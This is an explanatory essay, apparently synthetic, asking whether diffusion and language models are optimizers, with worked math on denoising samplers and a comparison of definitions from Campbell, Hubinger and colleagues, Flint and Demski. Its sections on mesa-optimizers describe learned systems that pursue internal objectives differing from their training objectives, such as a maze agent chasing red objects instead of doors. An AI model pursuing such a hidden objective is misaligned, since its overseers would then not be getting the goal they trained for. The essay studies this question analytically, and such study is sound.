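# Are generative AI models blind search processes or systems with internal objectives?

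## How diffusion models and language models are trained and produce output

A generative AI model is a program, built around a neural network, that produces new images, text or other data resembling its training examples. Stable Diffusion, one of the best known, turns a written description into a picture. In *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]*, a beginners' thread on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked, "Is it true that current image systems like stable diffusion are non-optimizers?" and how the answer should change our estimate of how likely AI systems are to become optimizers. An optimizer is, roughly, a system that searches among possible outputs for the ones that do best by some criterion. Optimizers particularly concern people who worry about advanced AI, because such a system might satisfy its criterion in ways its makers did not foresee.

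The respondent discussed language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, rather than image systems. The respondent said that language models are also non-optimizers but can simulate optimizers, because a model that continues a text by a human author has to imitate, more or less well, somebody with aims. A language model might still become an optimizer, the respondent added, either during training or later, when developers apply reinforcement learning (training by reward). LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads*, an index of the series, lists two threads under this title, from November 2022 and January 2023, so the exchange concerns the models of that time.

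Other writers describe the same process in quite different terms. Zhang, Hartl and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Evolutionary Algorithms*, argue that diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, carry out selection and mutation. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, describe the central operation of a diffusion model as a step of gradient ascent, a standard optimization method. These descriptions all refer to particular lines in a fairly short algorithm and are hard to judge without seeing it.

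### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling data. Take a training image x_0, written out as a long list of pixel values, and a list e of the same length whose entries are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Mix the two:

x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · e

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. At a = 1 the image is clean, and near a = 0 it is almost entirely noise. The square roots keep the variance constant, provided the original data have variance one. The subscript t counts steps of added noise, so a falls as t rises. This is the convention in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that the method could produce high-quality images, uses an alpha with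 a bar over it for the same quantity.

The network receives the noisy image x_t and the step number t, and its output is an estimate of the noise e. Write e_θ for the network with weights θ. Ho and colleagues train it to minimize

L = average of ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where the average runs over training images, noise levels and draws of noise. A single round of training goes like this. The training program picks an image at random, picks t at random from 1 to 1,000, draws some noise, mixes it in, and runs the network. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the squared error, and starts again with another image.

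A guess about the noise is also a guess about the image, because one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a) · ê) / √a

Here ê is the network's estimate of the noise, and x̂_0 is the resulting estimate of the clean image. This is why people call the network a denoiser, whether it outputs ê or x̂_0.

The loss L grades one guess about one noisy image at a time. Training never includes generating a whole picture from pure noise and grading it. Ho and colleagues derived L from a bound on how probable the model makes the training data, then dropped the derivation's weights on the different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, dropping the weights improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The change also made the model a very slightly worse probabilistic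 description of the data. The training objective therefore only indirectly promotes the image quality that people value in these models.

Stable Diffusion uses the same formulas but runs the process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. Its denoiser also takes the user's prompt as input, after a text encoder converts it into numbers. According to an explainer by the law firm Cravath, the encoder's makers trained it on pairs of texts and images.

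### From noise to picture

To make a new image one needs a sampler, an ordinary loop of hand-written code that starts from pure noise and calls the denoiser again and again. Suppose the current image x has signal level a, and the sampler is about to move to a slightly higher level b. In the form that Song and colleagues gave it, the step is

x_next = √b · x̂_0 + √(1 − b − s²) · ê + s · z

The term with x̂_0 is the network's current estimate of the clean image, scaled for the new noise level. The term with ê adds back most of the estimated noise. The last term adds fresh random noise z, in an amount s chosen by the person running the sampler.

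If s is zero at every step, no randomness enters after the start, so the initial noise and any prompt determine the final picture. Setting s² = (1 − b)/(1 − a) · (1 − a/b) instead gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues, which uses the same trained network. One can also skip most of the 1,000 noise levels without retraining the network, and Song and colleagues report that this lets their sampler make good images 10 to 50 times faster. When they started from the same noise and varied only the number of steps, the sampler with s = 0 produced images with similar high-level features.

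The loop holds one image at a time. It doesn't generate competing versions, compare scores, or return to an earlier state when a later one turns out badly. A user who asks for eight pictures gets eight separate runs, none of which affects the others. Zhang and colleagues compare the two terms with x̂_0 and ê in this formula to selection, and the fresh noise to mutation. Whether this comparison holds depends on how strictly one defines selection.

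### The score

There is a precise sense in which each step moves toward more probable images. Let p_t be the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level. The score is the gradient of log p_t: at any noisy image, it is the direction in which a small change raises the log density fastest. Nobody can write down p_t for photographs. But there is an old result, Tweedie's formula, that gives the score in terms of the best possible denoiser. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, state it in a form equivalent to

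score at x_t = (√a · x̂_0 − x_t) / (1 − a) = −ê / √(1 − a)

where x̂_0 and ê are now the ideal estimates. The guess at the noise, with its sign reversed and its size adjusted, simply is the score. A network that has learned to recognize noise has thereby learned which way probability increases, although no one ever gave it a probability to look at.

This is why Buchanan and colleagues remark that the ideal denoiser takes one step of gradient ascent on the log density. Ho and colleagues had earlier observed that their sampler resembles Langevin dynamics, a procedure that draws samples from a density by following the gradient of its logarithm while adding noise. In both descriptions, the density is that of *noisy* images, and it changes from one step to the next as the noise level falls.

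### What a perfect denoiser would do

When many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, with each image weighted by how likely it is to be the source. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes that this average is the unique global minimum of the training loss. It also notes that for a finite training set one can write the answer down exactly. With training images x_1, …, x_N it is

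x̂_0 = w_1 · x_1 + … + w_N · x_N

where each weight w_i is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √a · x_i‖² / (2(1 − a))) and the weights add up to one. In words: shrink every training image by √a, measure how far the noisy image lies from each, and let the near ones count for much more than the far ones.

Hunt and colleagues describe this as a game in which the denoiser guesses which training image is under the noise. Guessing is hard when there is a lot of noise, so the weights on the training images are nearly equal and the estimate is a blur close to their average. It gets easier as the noise falls, until practically all the weight is on a single image. A sampler that uses this ideal denoiser at every step therefore ends at one of the training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the result as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from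 the training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that "ideal diffusion models memorize".

The conclusion depends on reducing the noise to zero. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) constructs a case in which the training points lie on a grid and the sampler never reduces the noise below a small positive level. In this case, even the exact formula produces varied outputs that lie at a distance from every training point.

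A diffusion model that perfectly minimized its training objective, L, would only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new images, so Kamb and Ganguli infer that they must have failed to reach the minimum of L. Anyone who argues that a model pursues L because training minimized L therefore has to account for the fact that the useful models are the ones that didn't reach the minimum.

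### An example with two data points

The smallest interesting case is a training set with only two members, the numbers −1 and +1, equally common. Buchanan and colleagues use it in slightly different units. The weighted average is now the weight on +1 minus the weight on −1. Putting the two points into the formula, the ratio of the weights is exp(2√a · x/(1 − a)), and the average works out as

x̂_0 = tanh(√a · x / (1 − a))

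where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at zero.

Suppose the sampler has reached x = 0.3 at a = 0.5. Then √a · x/(1 − a) is 0.707 × 0.3 / 0.5, or about 0.42, and the tanh of that is about 0.40. The denoiser has put a weight of 0.70 on +1 and 0.30 on −1. The noise estimate that goes with it is (0.3 − 0.707 × 0.40)/0.707, about 0.02. A noiseless step to a = 0.8 then gives 0.894 × 0.40 + 0.447 × 0.02, or about 0.37. Two further steps, to a = 0.95 and then to a = 1, finish the job:

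| Signal level a | Current x | Weight on +1 | Estimate x̂_0 | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The output is +1, a training point. If the sampler had been at −0.3, every sign would have been reversed and the output would have been −1. Without added noise, the sign of the starting x determines which training point the sampler reaches.

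The example also shows why one step is not enough. A sampler that accepted the first estimate would have returned 0.40, which is unlike any value in the data. For images, the first estimate would be a blurred mixture of many pictures. Buchanan and colleagues make this point about inputs near zero at high noise, where the ideal denoiser returns roughly zero, midway between the only two values in the data.

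At x = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the score is about −0.03, so probability increases very slightly in the direction away from +1. With that much noise, the two data points have merged into one hump with its peak at zero. The rise in x from 0.30 to 0.37 comes from the change of scale between the two noise levels, not from the score. Once a is above 0.5, the hump splits in two, and at the next row of the table the score is about +2.3, strongly toward +1.

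If the sampler also adds noise, in the amount that Ho and colleagues use, the step from a = 0.5 to a = 0.8 gives roughly x = 0.36 + 0.39 · z. About one time in six, z is negative enough to make x negative, and the run may well finish at −1. The sampler draws z only once, without checking where it leads, and continues from the result.

### Language models and one-pass generators

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During the main phase of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 1.39 if it was 0.25. To generate text, a sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the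 longer text. As with diffusion, training scores each prediction separately, people write the loop that generates the output, and the loop keeps one draft without going back to revise it. The person running the sampler can make the draws less random or have it always take the most probable token, but always taking the most probable token does not always find the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. The sampler picks A because it does not look ahead, and it produces a text with probability 0.3, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

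Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, use a network called the generator to turn a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass, without a loop. Engineers train the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, and they adjust the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. After training, they need only the generator. Song and colleagues put the time to make 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one graphics card at about 20 hours for the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues and less than a minute for a GAN. According to Cravath, GANs remain in use for certain image tasks. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that GANs and diffusion models both turn a simple random distribution into a complicated one. If repeated refinement is what makes a diffusion model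 evolutionary or goal-directed, then a GAN that produced equally good pictures would lack that property, and nobody could tell the difference from the pictures.

### Three places where a search could happen

Training is a search over a modern network's millions or billions of weights, which the training program adjusts step by step to reduce the loss. *Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration* (2025) names Adam and its variant AdamW, which both use the gradient of the loss, as the default choices for GANs, diffusion models and transformers (the design behind nearly all language models). Nobody disputes that this is optimization toward an objective, but the objective is in the training code, and the search ends before a user types a prompt. The resulting weights need not contain any representation of the loss used to train them.

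The sampling loops above do not obviously search over pictures or texts. But each step calls a large network with many layers, which the formulas treat as a closed box that takes in x_t and returns ê. Training could conceivably have produced layers that evaluate several possible results and favour some of them by an internal criterion. The sampler's code would not show this, so finding out would require examining what the network computes, or at least testing how it behaves.

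Anyone can also search outside the model by generating many outputs and keeping the good ones. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for doing this. The simplest, best-of-N, runs the sampler N times, scores the results with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward function might estimate how attractive a picture is or how stable a protein is. More efficient methods choose among half-finished samples by their predicted reward. Uehara and colleagues contrast these methods, which leave the trained weights unchanged, with post-training, in which developers use the reward to change the weights, which makes the search part of training again. A search outside the model can also be literally evolutionary. The paper that names Adam as the default studies evolutionary search over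 embeddings, the lists of numbers that a generator takes as input, and compares it with Adam.

Much of the disagreement over whether generative models are optimizers comes from confusing the places where optimization can occur. Stable Diffusion was produced by optimization, but this does not imply that it optimizes anything when it generates an image. If a company's image service generates twenty candidates and shows the customer the best one, the service is selecting among images, but the diffusion model inside it may not be. Nor does the absence of any comparison of alternatives in the sampler show that the system has no internal objectives, because the network does nearly all of the computing and has to be examined too.

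## Definitions of blind search, optimization and internal objective

Whether an image generator is an optimizer depends a good deal on how one defines "optimizer", and "blind" is no clearer. Definitions differ even on simple cases. A growing tree is an optimizing system under one definition but only the product of an optimizer under another. It helps to compare the definitions on a single case, in which a user gives a trained diffusion model one prompt. The sampler draws one array of starting noise, calls the denoiser fifty times and returns one picture.

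### Blind variation and blind search

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces many ideas without knowing which are good and keeps the ones that turn out well, much as evolution produces many mutations and keeps a few. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell as calling this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko concedes that such a theory can be stated in a way that makes it true by definition, in which case it would apply to an image generator only because it applies to everything.

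A more substantial claim needs a definition of "blind". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, finds three meanings in the debate. Variation may be *undirected*, meaning that a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of appearing. It may be *random*, meaning that all variants are equally likely. Or it may be *unjustified*, meaning that whoever produces a variant does not know in advance whether it is worthwhile.

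Biologists mean undirected variation. Kronfeldner takes a formal version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let u be the probability that a gene of type A mutates into type a, and v the probability of the reverse mutation. Mutation is directed if

u > v, and u > v because a is fitter than A

and otherwise it is undirected. The word "because" matters here. Ultraviolet light and certain chemicals make some mutations much more common than others, so the chances are far from equal, but mutation remains undirected as long as fitness is not what makes the difference.

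Evolution combines blind variation with selection that is not blind. Suppose a mutation that protects bacteria against an antibiotic occurs once in ten million cell divisions, whether or not the antibiotic is present. The variation is blind because it doesn't depend on whether the mutation would help. But once someone adds the antibiotic, selection favors the mutation, and nearly all the survivors will carry it. People who call evolution a blind process usually mean only the variation.

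Campbell's use of "blind" changed. According to Kronfeldner, his wording in 1960 suggests that correct and incorrect trials must be equally likely, which is more than biologists require, and in 1974 he explained that he meant "unjustified". Kronfeldner compares the meanings on a scale of coupling, which measures how far the factors that will select among variants already influence which variants appear. Variation is undirected at zero coupling, while at 100 per cent every variant is adaptive from the start and selection plays no role, which was roughly Lamarck's view of evolution. Biologists call variation blind only at zero coupling, but Campbell's later sense covers everything below 100 per cent. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tries to settle the dispute by describing each idea with three quantities: its initial probability of generation,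 its final utility, and any prior knowledge of that utility.

In the picture example, the starting noise is undirected, and so is the fresh noise that some samplers add at each step, because the sampler draws both from the same normal distribution regardless of the prompt or the picture that is forming. But an ideal denoiser's noise estimate, with its sign reversed, points along the score, so its correction favours more probable images because they are more probable. This correction meets Sober's condition for directed variation, with probability in place of fitness.

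The sampler produces one picture and accepts it, with no selection afterwards. A single run is therefore more like Lamarck's scheme than Darwin's, unless one places selection inside the denoising step, as Zhang and colleagues do when they call diffusion an evolutionary algorithm. The generator is still blind in Campbell's later sense, since it may draw a six-fingered hand and nothing in the loop would detect the mistake. That sense is broad enough to include a doctor's diagnosis.

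Gabora (2013) makes an objection to Campbell's account of creativity that also applies here. When an artist draws a series of sketches, each sketch affects the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches are not a population of rivals from which to select. The fifty noisy images in a run are not rivals either, since each replaces the one before. The parallel is imperfect, because the density that guides the sampler changes on a fixed schedule regardless of what the last image looked like, but this difference does not make the images a population.

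In computer science, "blind search", also called "uninformed search", means searching without an estimate of which options are closer to the goal. For example, a program that uses breadth-first search to find the way out of a maze tries every square one step from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and so on. It can recognize the exit only when it reaches it. An informed search uses an estimate of the distance to the exit, called a heuristic, to try the most promising squares first.

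A blind search over images would be hopeless. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The sampler reaches a plausible image in fifty steps because the denoiser gives it a direction at each step. But it lacks other parts of a search, since it keeps no set of alternatives and does not test whether it has reached a goal. It stops when the schedule of noise levels runs out, whatever the image looks like. Training does not fit the term "blind search" much better, because it follows the gradient of the loss.

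### Search for a high score inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became the standard definition of an optimizer in discussions of AI safety. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Two systems with the same behaviour can therefore differ in whether they are optimizers, because the definition depends on the algorithm each system runs.

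Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of a system that is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but it doesn't run a search. The optimizer was the person who designed it by searching through possible caps. Neural networks that classify images are generally similar, because training searches for weights that give few errors, while the finished network just computes a label. A network that predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the plan with the best prediction would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, which engineers designed to look ahead through a tree of possible actions before rating them. They worry that training might produce an optimizer without anyone intending it.

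When this happens, there are two optimizers. The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*, and its criterion, which we have called the training objective, is the *base objective*. The trained network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion it uses to choose among outputs is its *mesa-objective*, or internal objective. Programmers write only the base objective; the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training.

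The main illustration is evolution, which to a first approximation selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Humans also search among plans for ones that serve their own goals, which differ from evolution's. Hardly anyone cares about the frequency of their genes in the population, and many people decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, but the example does establish that one optimizer can produce another with a different objective, and that a process of blind variation can produce an optimizer that plans ahead.

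"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes how a mismatch might arise in software. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the agent could learn either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

The *behavioural objective* is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, since it perfectly achieves the objective of doing exactly what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a more discriminating way of reading goals from behaviour, because it ascribes goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. But under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has an internal objective.

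Whether the image generator meets the definition depends on which part we examine. The sampler doesn't, because it never has more than one candidate. The denoiser might, depending on what its layers compute, which we can't tell from the loss it was trained on. For example, there are two ways to program the ideal denoiser for a training set of two numbers, −1 and +1. One program scores each data point by its distance from the noisy input, turns the scores into weights and returns the weighted average. The other evaluates the tanh formula from the last section and gets the same number without representing two candidates.

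These programs produce the same output as each other for every input, but the one that compares data points is much closer to being an optimizer. It has a list of candidates and an explicit score, and when little noise remains, it puts almost all the weight on the best-scoring candidate. At high noise it blends the candidates, which is hardly a search for the best one. Its objective would be closeness to the current noisy input, not a preference about how pictures should look, let alone about anything outside the computer. So even a clear finding of internal search would leave open whether the objective was one to worry about.

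Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that search is the right criterion. In another footnote, they say their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it is not necessary, a denoiser that does no search might still have a coherent but unsafe objective.

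### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior, without reference to its internal workings. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

His main example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software doesn't behave like this. The basin is narrower than Flint suggests, though. With his step size of 0.001, overwriting x with −1 makes the program settle on minus the square root of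 two, and overwriting it with 100 makes the steps overshoot further and further. He does say that all basins are finite, and that a system outside its basin no longer moves toward its old target.

A team building a house passes the test because the builders will rebuild a wall if someone pulls it down. A tree also passes. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow to full size, and Flint counts all the fully grown shapes as the target set. Billiard balls fail because moving one changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite fails because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. The bottle cap fails because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint writes that a network that recognizes faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system.

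*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a well-known image-editing method that carries out this test on a diffusion model. The method takes a crude painting made of coloured strokes, adds noise to it up to some level t_0, and runs the sampler from there to remove the noise. At t_0 = 0 the painting is unchanged, and at t_0 = 1 the sampler starts from pure noise as usual. In effect, the method interrupts the sampler partway through a run and replaces its current image with a noisy painting. The higher t_0 is, the earlier in the run this disturbance occurs.

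They tried a range of t_0 values on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. They measured realism by a statistical distance between the generated images and real ones, and faithfulness by the squared distance between the output and the painting. As t_0 rises, the outputs become more realistic and less faithful. For reasonable paintings, values between 0.3 and 0.6 work well, producing images that look like photographs and keep the layout of the strokes. *High-Fidelity Guided Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) reports the same trade-off for models that work on compressed images, such as Stable Diffusion.

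So the sampler absorbs early disturbances, and those in the middle of a run change which realistic picture comes out, much as a lost branch changes the shape of the tree. Late ones remain visible. Meng and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain why. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to the painting, d the number of values in the image, and C an upper limit on the squared length of the score. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

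‖painting − output‖² ≤ σ² · (C·σ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

When σ is small and d is large, the right-hand side is close to d·σ², so the output differs from the painting by no more than about σ per value. Strokes that are wrong by much more than that will still be wrong in the output. The amount of noise needed depends on the painting. For an all-white image, which is far from any realistic picture, Meng and colleagues recommend a large t_0 and accept that little of the original will survive.

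The two-number example shows the same thing on a small scale. The noiseless run from the last section started at x = 0.30 and ended at +1. If we overwrite x with 0.03 at the start, where a = 0.5, the three steps still bring it to 0.97. If we make the same change before the last step, where a = 0.95, the output is 0.53, far from both data points. A sampler with more steps left at that stage would have ended closer to a data point, while one that had already finished could not have corrected the change at all.

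Whether the generator counts as an optimizing system depends heavily on how we describe the target set. It qualifies for most of its run if the target is the set of realistic pictures, but, like the billiard table, it does not qualify if the target is the one picture that this prompt and this starting noise would have produced. The method of Meng and colleagues is also a fairly gentle disturbance, because it adds the amount of noise that the denoiser expects at that stage. A harsher disturbance would be to set the sampler's step counter to its last value at the beginning of a run. The denoiser would then treat pure noise as an almost clean image, and the output would still be mostly noise.

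Besides robustness, Flint describes optimizing systems along two dimensions. *Duality* is how separable the part that optimizes is from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, while a tree is not. The image generator is dual because the denoiser and loop are separate from the array of pixels they optimize, and small damage to the code would ruin it. *Retargetability* is how far a tiny change can give the system a different target. The image generator is highly retargetable, since replacing "cat" with "dog" in the prompt changes its target. The robot is also highly retargetable, and a ball rolling down a valley is much less so.

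The ball in the valley also passes Flint's test, so the test is easy to pass. *Defining optimization*, another essay, lists simple attractors like this among the hard cases, since people are mostly interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. It also lists trivial targets, since one can always declare that whatever a system ended up doing was what it was optimizing for. Flint's test also doesn't apply to systems that reach the answer in one go. A program that minimizes a function by finding where its derivative is zero has no running estimate to overwrite. A GAN doesn't have one either, so it falls outside Flint's definition regardless of how good its pictures are.

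### Steering along a single path

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that their definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. A *selection* process can try any element of its search space. It gets direct feedback on how good each element is, and only its final choice matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate, evaluates it and tries again. Natural selection is another example. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, can take only one path. It gets partial feedback along the way, and every choice affects what it can do next. To say that a control process hit a small target, we have to compare the outcome with others that never happened.

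Thermostats are controllers, and Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals without any apparent representation of a target. Missiles may track their target with a simple model of the world, but they probably steer by formula, so even they would have no internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside. It has to play each game once, move by move, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the stage of the chess program.

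The sampler looks like a controller in how it runs, but one of the criteria Demski considers places it with selection. It follows a single path without backtracking, and at each step the denoiser computes a correction from the current image. *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”*, part of the same discussion, gives a similar example, in which somebody who writes a poem one line at a time is not really searching over the space of poems. Demski's criterion is whether we care about outcomes along the way, as with a thermostat, or only about the end result, as with a search algorithm. With the sampler, we care only about the final image, not the half-denoised ones.

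Demski finds no single criterion that separates selection from control the way he wants. He ends by wondering whether they are two kinds of object or two kinds of analysis that we can apply to the same object. The second seems right for the image generator. We can analyze it from outside as a controller, a process that has one chance to produce a good picture. We can also treat it as a possible selection process and look inside it for candidates and scores.

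In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies the distinction to trained networks. *Mesa-searchers* run an internal search. *Mesa-controllers* include mesa-searchers and networks that steer effectively towards an objective by simpler means, such as thermostat-like rules or memorized interventions. He argues for this broader term because a controller that doesn't search is as concerning as an equally effective searcher. He also calls search "an incredibly ambiguous concept" and describes a continuum that starts with brute force and search with heuristics. Next come methods like Newton's, which iterate but exploit the structure of the problem, then calculus, which finds the answer without iterating, and finally decision trees and lookup tables. An image generator would be hard to place on this continuum because its loop iterates somewhat as Newton's method does,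 while an ideal denoiser, which ends up retrieving training images, is close to a lookup table.

Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" covers every highly competent system. Demski agreed and added that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, though he was unsure how to define this. He gave the example of a system that answers each question well but does nothing to steer the world beyond the answer, which would be too myopic to count. The denoiser may well be such a system. Its loss measures the error in one guess about one noisy image, so training does not reward a worse guess now that would lead to a better picture ten steps later. The loop turns these myopic guesses into steady movement towards a picture.

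In the same essay, Demski considers another criterion: whether a system represents its objective explicitly and separately from its knowledge of the world. He thinks this may be what matters most for misalignment. One learned bad habit gives a system no particular reason to pick up others that serve the same end, but a stored goal does. The prompt is a separate input and changing it changes the result, but that is not enough to make it such an objective. The training loss only requires the denoiser to use the prompt as evidence about what is under the noise, the way someone uses a caption to make out a blurred photograph. Whether the network also treats the prompt as a standard for the picture to meet depends on its internal workings.

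### Why the two categories are not alternatives

Some systems, such as the face recognizer and the bottle cap, are not blind search processes and have no internal objective. A system can also be a blind search process with an internal objective. For example, a network could generate plans at random, score each against a stored objective and carry out the best. Its variation would be as blind as evolution's, and it would fully meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Campbell believed that people are somewhat like this. In his theory, thinkers have problems to solve and find solutions by blind variation.

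Neither good guidance nor the use of random numbers shows whether a generator has an internal objective. The sampler by itself has too much guidance to be a blind search and too few candidates to be any other kind of search. Determining whether the denoiser meets the definitions that refer to internal structure requires examining that structure.

| Definition | What it requires | Provisional verdict on one picture | What would change the verdict |
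|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected variation (biology) | The usefulness of a variant has no influence on its chance of appearing | True of the noise, false of the denoiser's corrections | Corrections that bear no relation to the score |
| Unjustified variation (Campbell in 1974) | No advance knowledge that a variant is worthwhile | Yes, as for nearly every fallible process | A generator whose pictures are guaranteed to succeed |
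| Uninformed search (computer science) | Alternatives to try and a test for the goal, with no estimate of which alternative is nearer | No | A sampler that tries many pictures in an order unrelated to their promise |
| Internal search for a high score | Candidates inside the system and an explicit objective that ranks them | No for the sampler, open for the denoiser | A part of the network that scores several candidates, where altering the scores alters the picture |
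| Optimizing system | Movement to a small target set from a wide range of states, despite disturbance | Yes for realistic pictures until late in the run; no for one particular picture | Early disturbances that regularly lead to unrealistic pictures |
| Selection | Trying several options, evaluating each, and returning the best | No for the sampler, open for the denoiser | Branching and comparison within a single run |
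| Control | One path, with feedback that steers it towards a target | Yes for the sampler and denoiser together; doubtful for the denoiser alone, which may be too myopic | Corrections that ignore the current image, or, for the denoiser alone, guesses that sacrifice accuracy now for a better picture later |
| Explicitly represented values | An objective stored separately from knowledge of the world | Open | A component that sets what the picture must satisfy and that one can change without altering what the model knows about images |

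## Testing whether denoising is an evolutionary algorithm

Zhang and colleagues ask whether the similarity between diffusion models and evolutionary algorithms is an analogy or a deeper mathematical duality, and they conclude that diffusion models "inherently perform evolutionary algorithms". *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) roughly defines an evolutionary algorithm as one that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over many generations by selecting, recombining and mutating its members. A single run of an image generator holds only one image, so it looks like a poor match for this definition. Zhang and colleagues support their claim with a derivation, so we can check what each step assumes.

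### Deriving an evolutionary algorithm from the sampler

The derivation starts with a fitness function f, which gives every candidate a number. A candidate might be the settings of a controller that balances a pole, and its fitness might be how long the pole stays up. Zhang and colleagues choose a second function g that turns fitness into probability density:

p(x) = g[f(x)]

Fitter candidates are now more probable, so we can search for good candidates by sampling from p, which is what diffusion models do.

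At each step the sampler needs x̂_0, the estimate of the clean data, which an image generator gets from its trained network. Zhang and colleagues get it from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence. Here the hypothesis is that candidate x is under the noise, and the evidence is the current noisy point x_t:

p(x | x_t) = p(x_t | x) · g[f(x)] / p(x_t)

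The first factor on the right is easy to compute because we know how the noise gets in: it is a normal density with its centre at √a · x and variance 1 − a. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Since a denoiser trained on squared error learns an average, Zhang and colleagues take the average of x under these probabilities. They can't average over every possible candidate, so they use the N members of the current population, x_1 to x_N. For a member at position x, the estimate is

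x̂_0 = (Q_1 · K_1 · x_1 + … + Q_N · K_N · x_N) / (Q_1 · K_1 + … + Q_N · K_N)

where Q_j = g[f(x_j)] depends on the fitness of member j, and K_j = exp(−‖x − √a · x_j‖² / (2(1 − a))) depends on how near it is. Each member then takes the ordinary sampler step towards its own x̂_0, with some fresh noise added, and the program repeats this for the whole population at the next noise level. Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm Diffusion Evolution.

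In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues match the parts of the formula to evolutionary processes. Q is selection, because fitter members have more influence on where the others go. The averaging acts like genetic recombination, and the fresh noise is mutation. K is reproductive isolation, which in biology means that populations no longer interbreed. A member responds mainly to others within a radius of about √((1 − a)/a), which is 3 when a = 0.1, 1 when a = 0.5 and 0.1 when a = 0.99.

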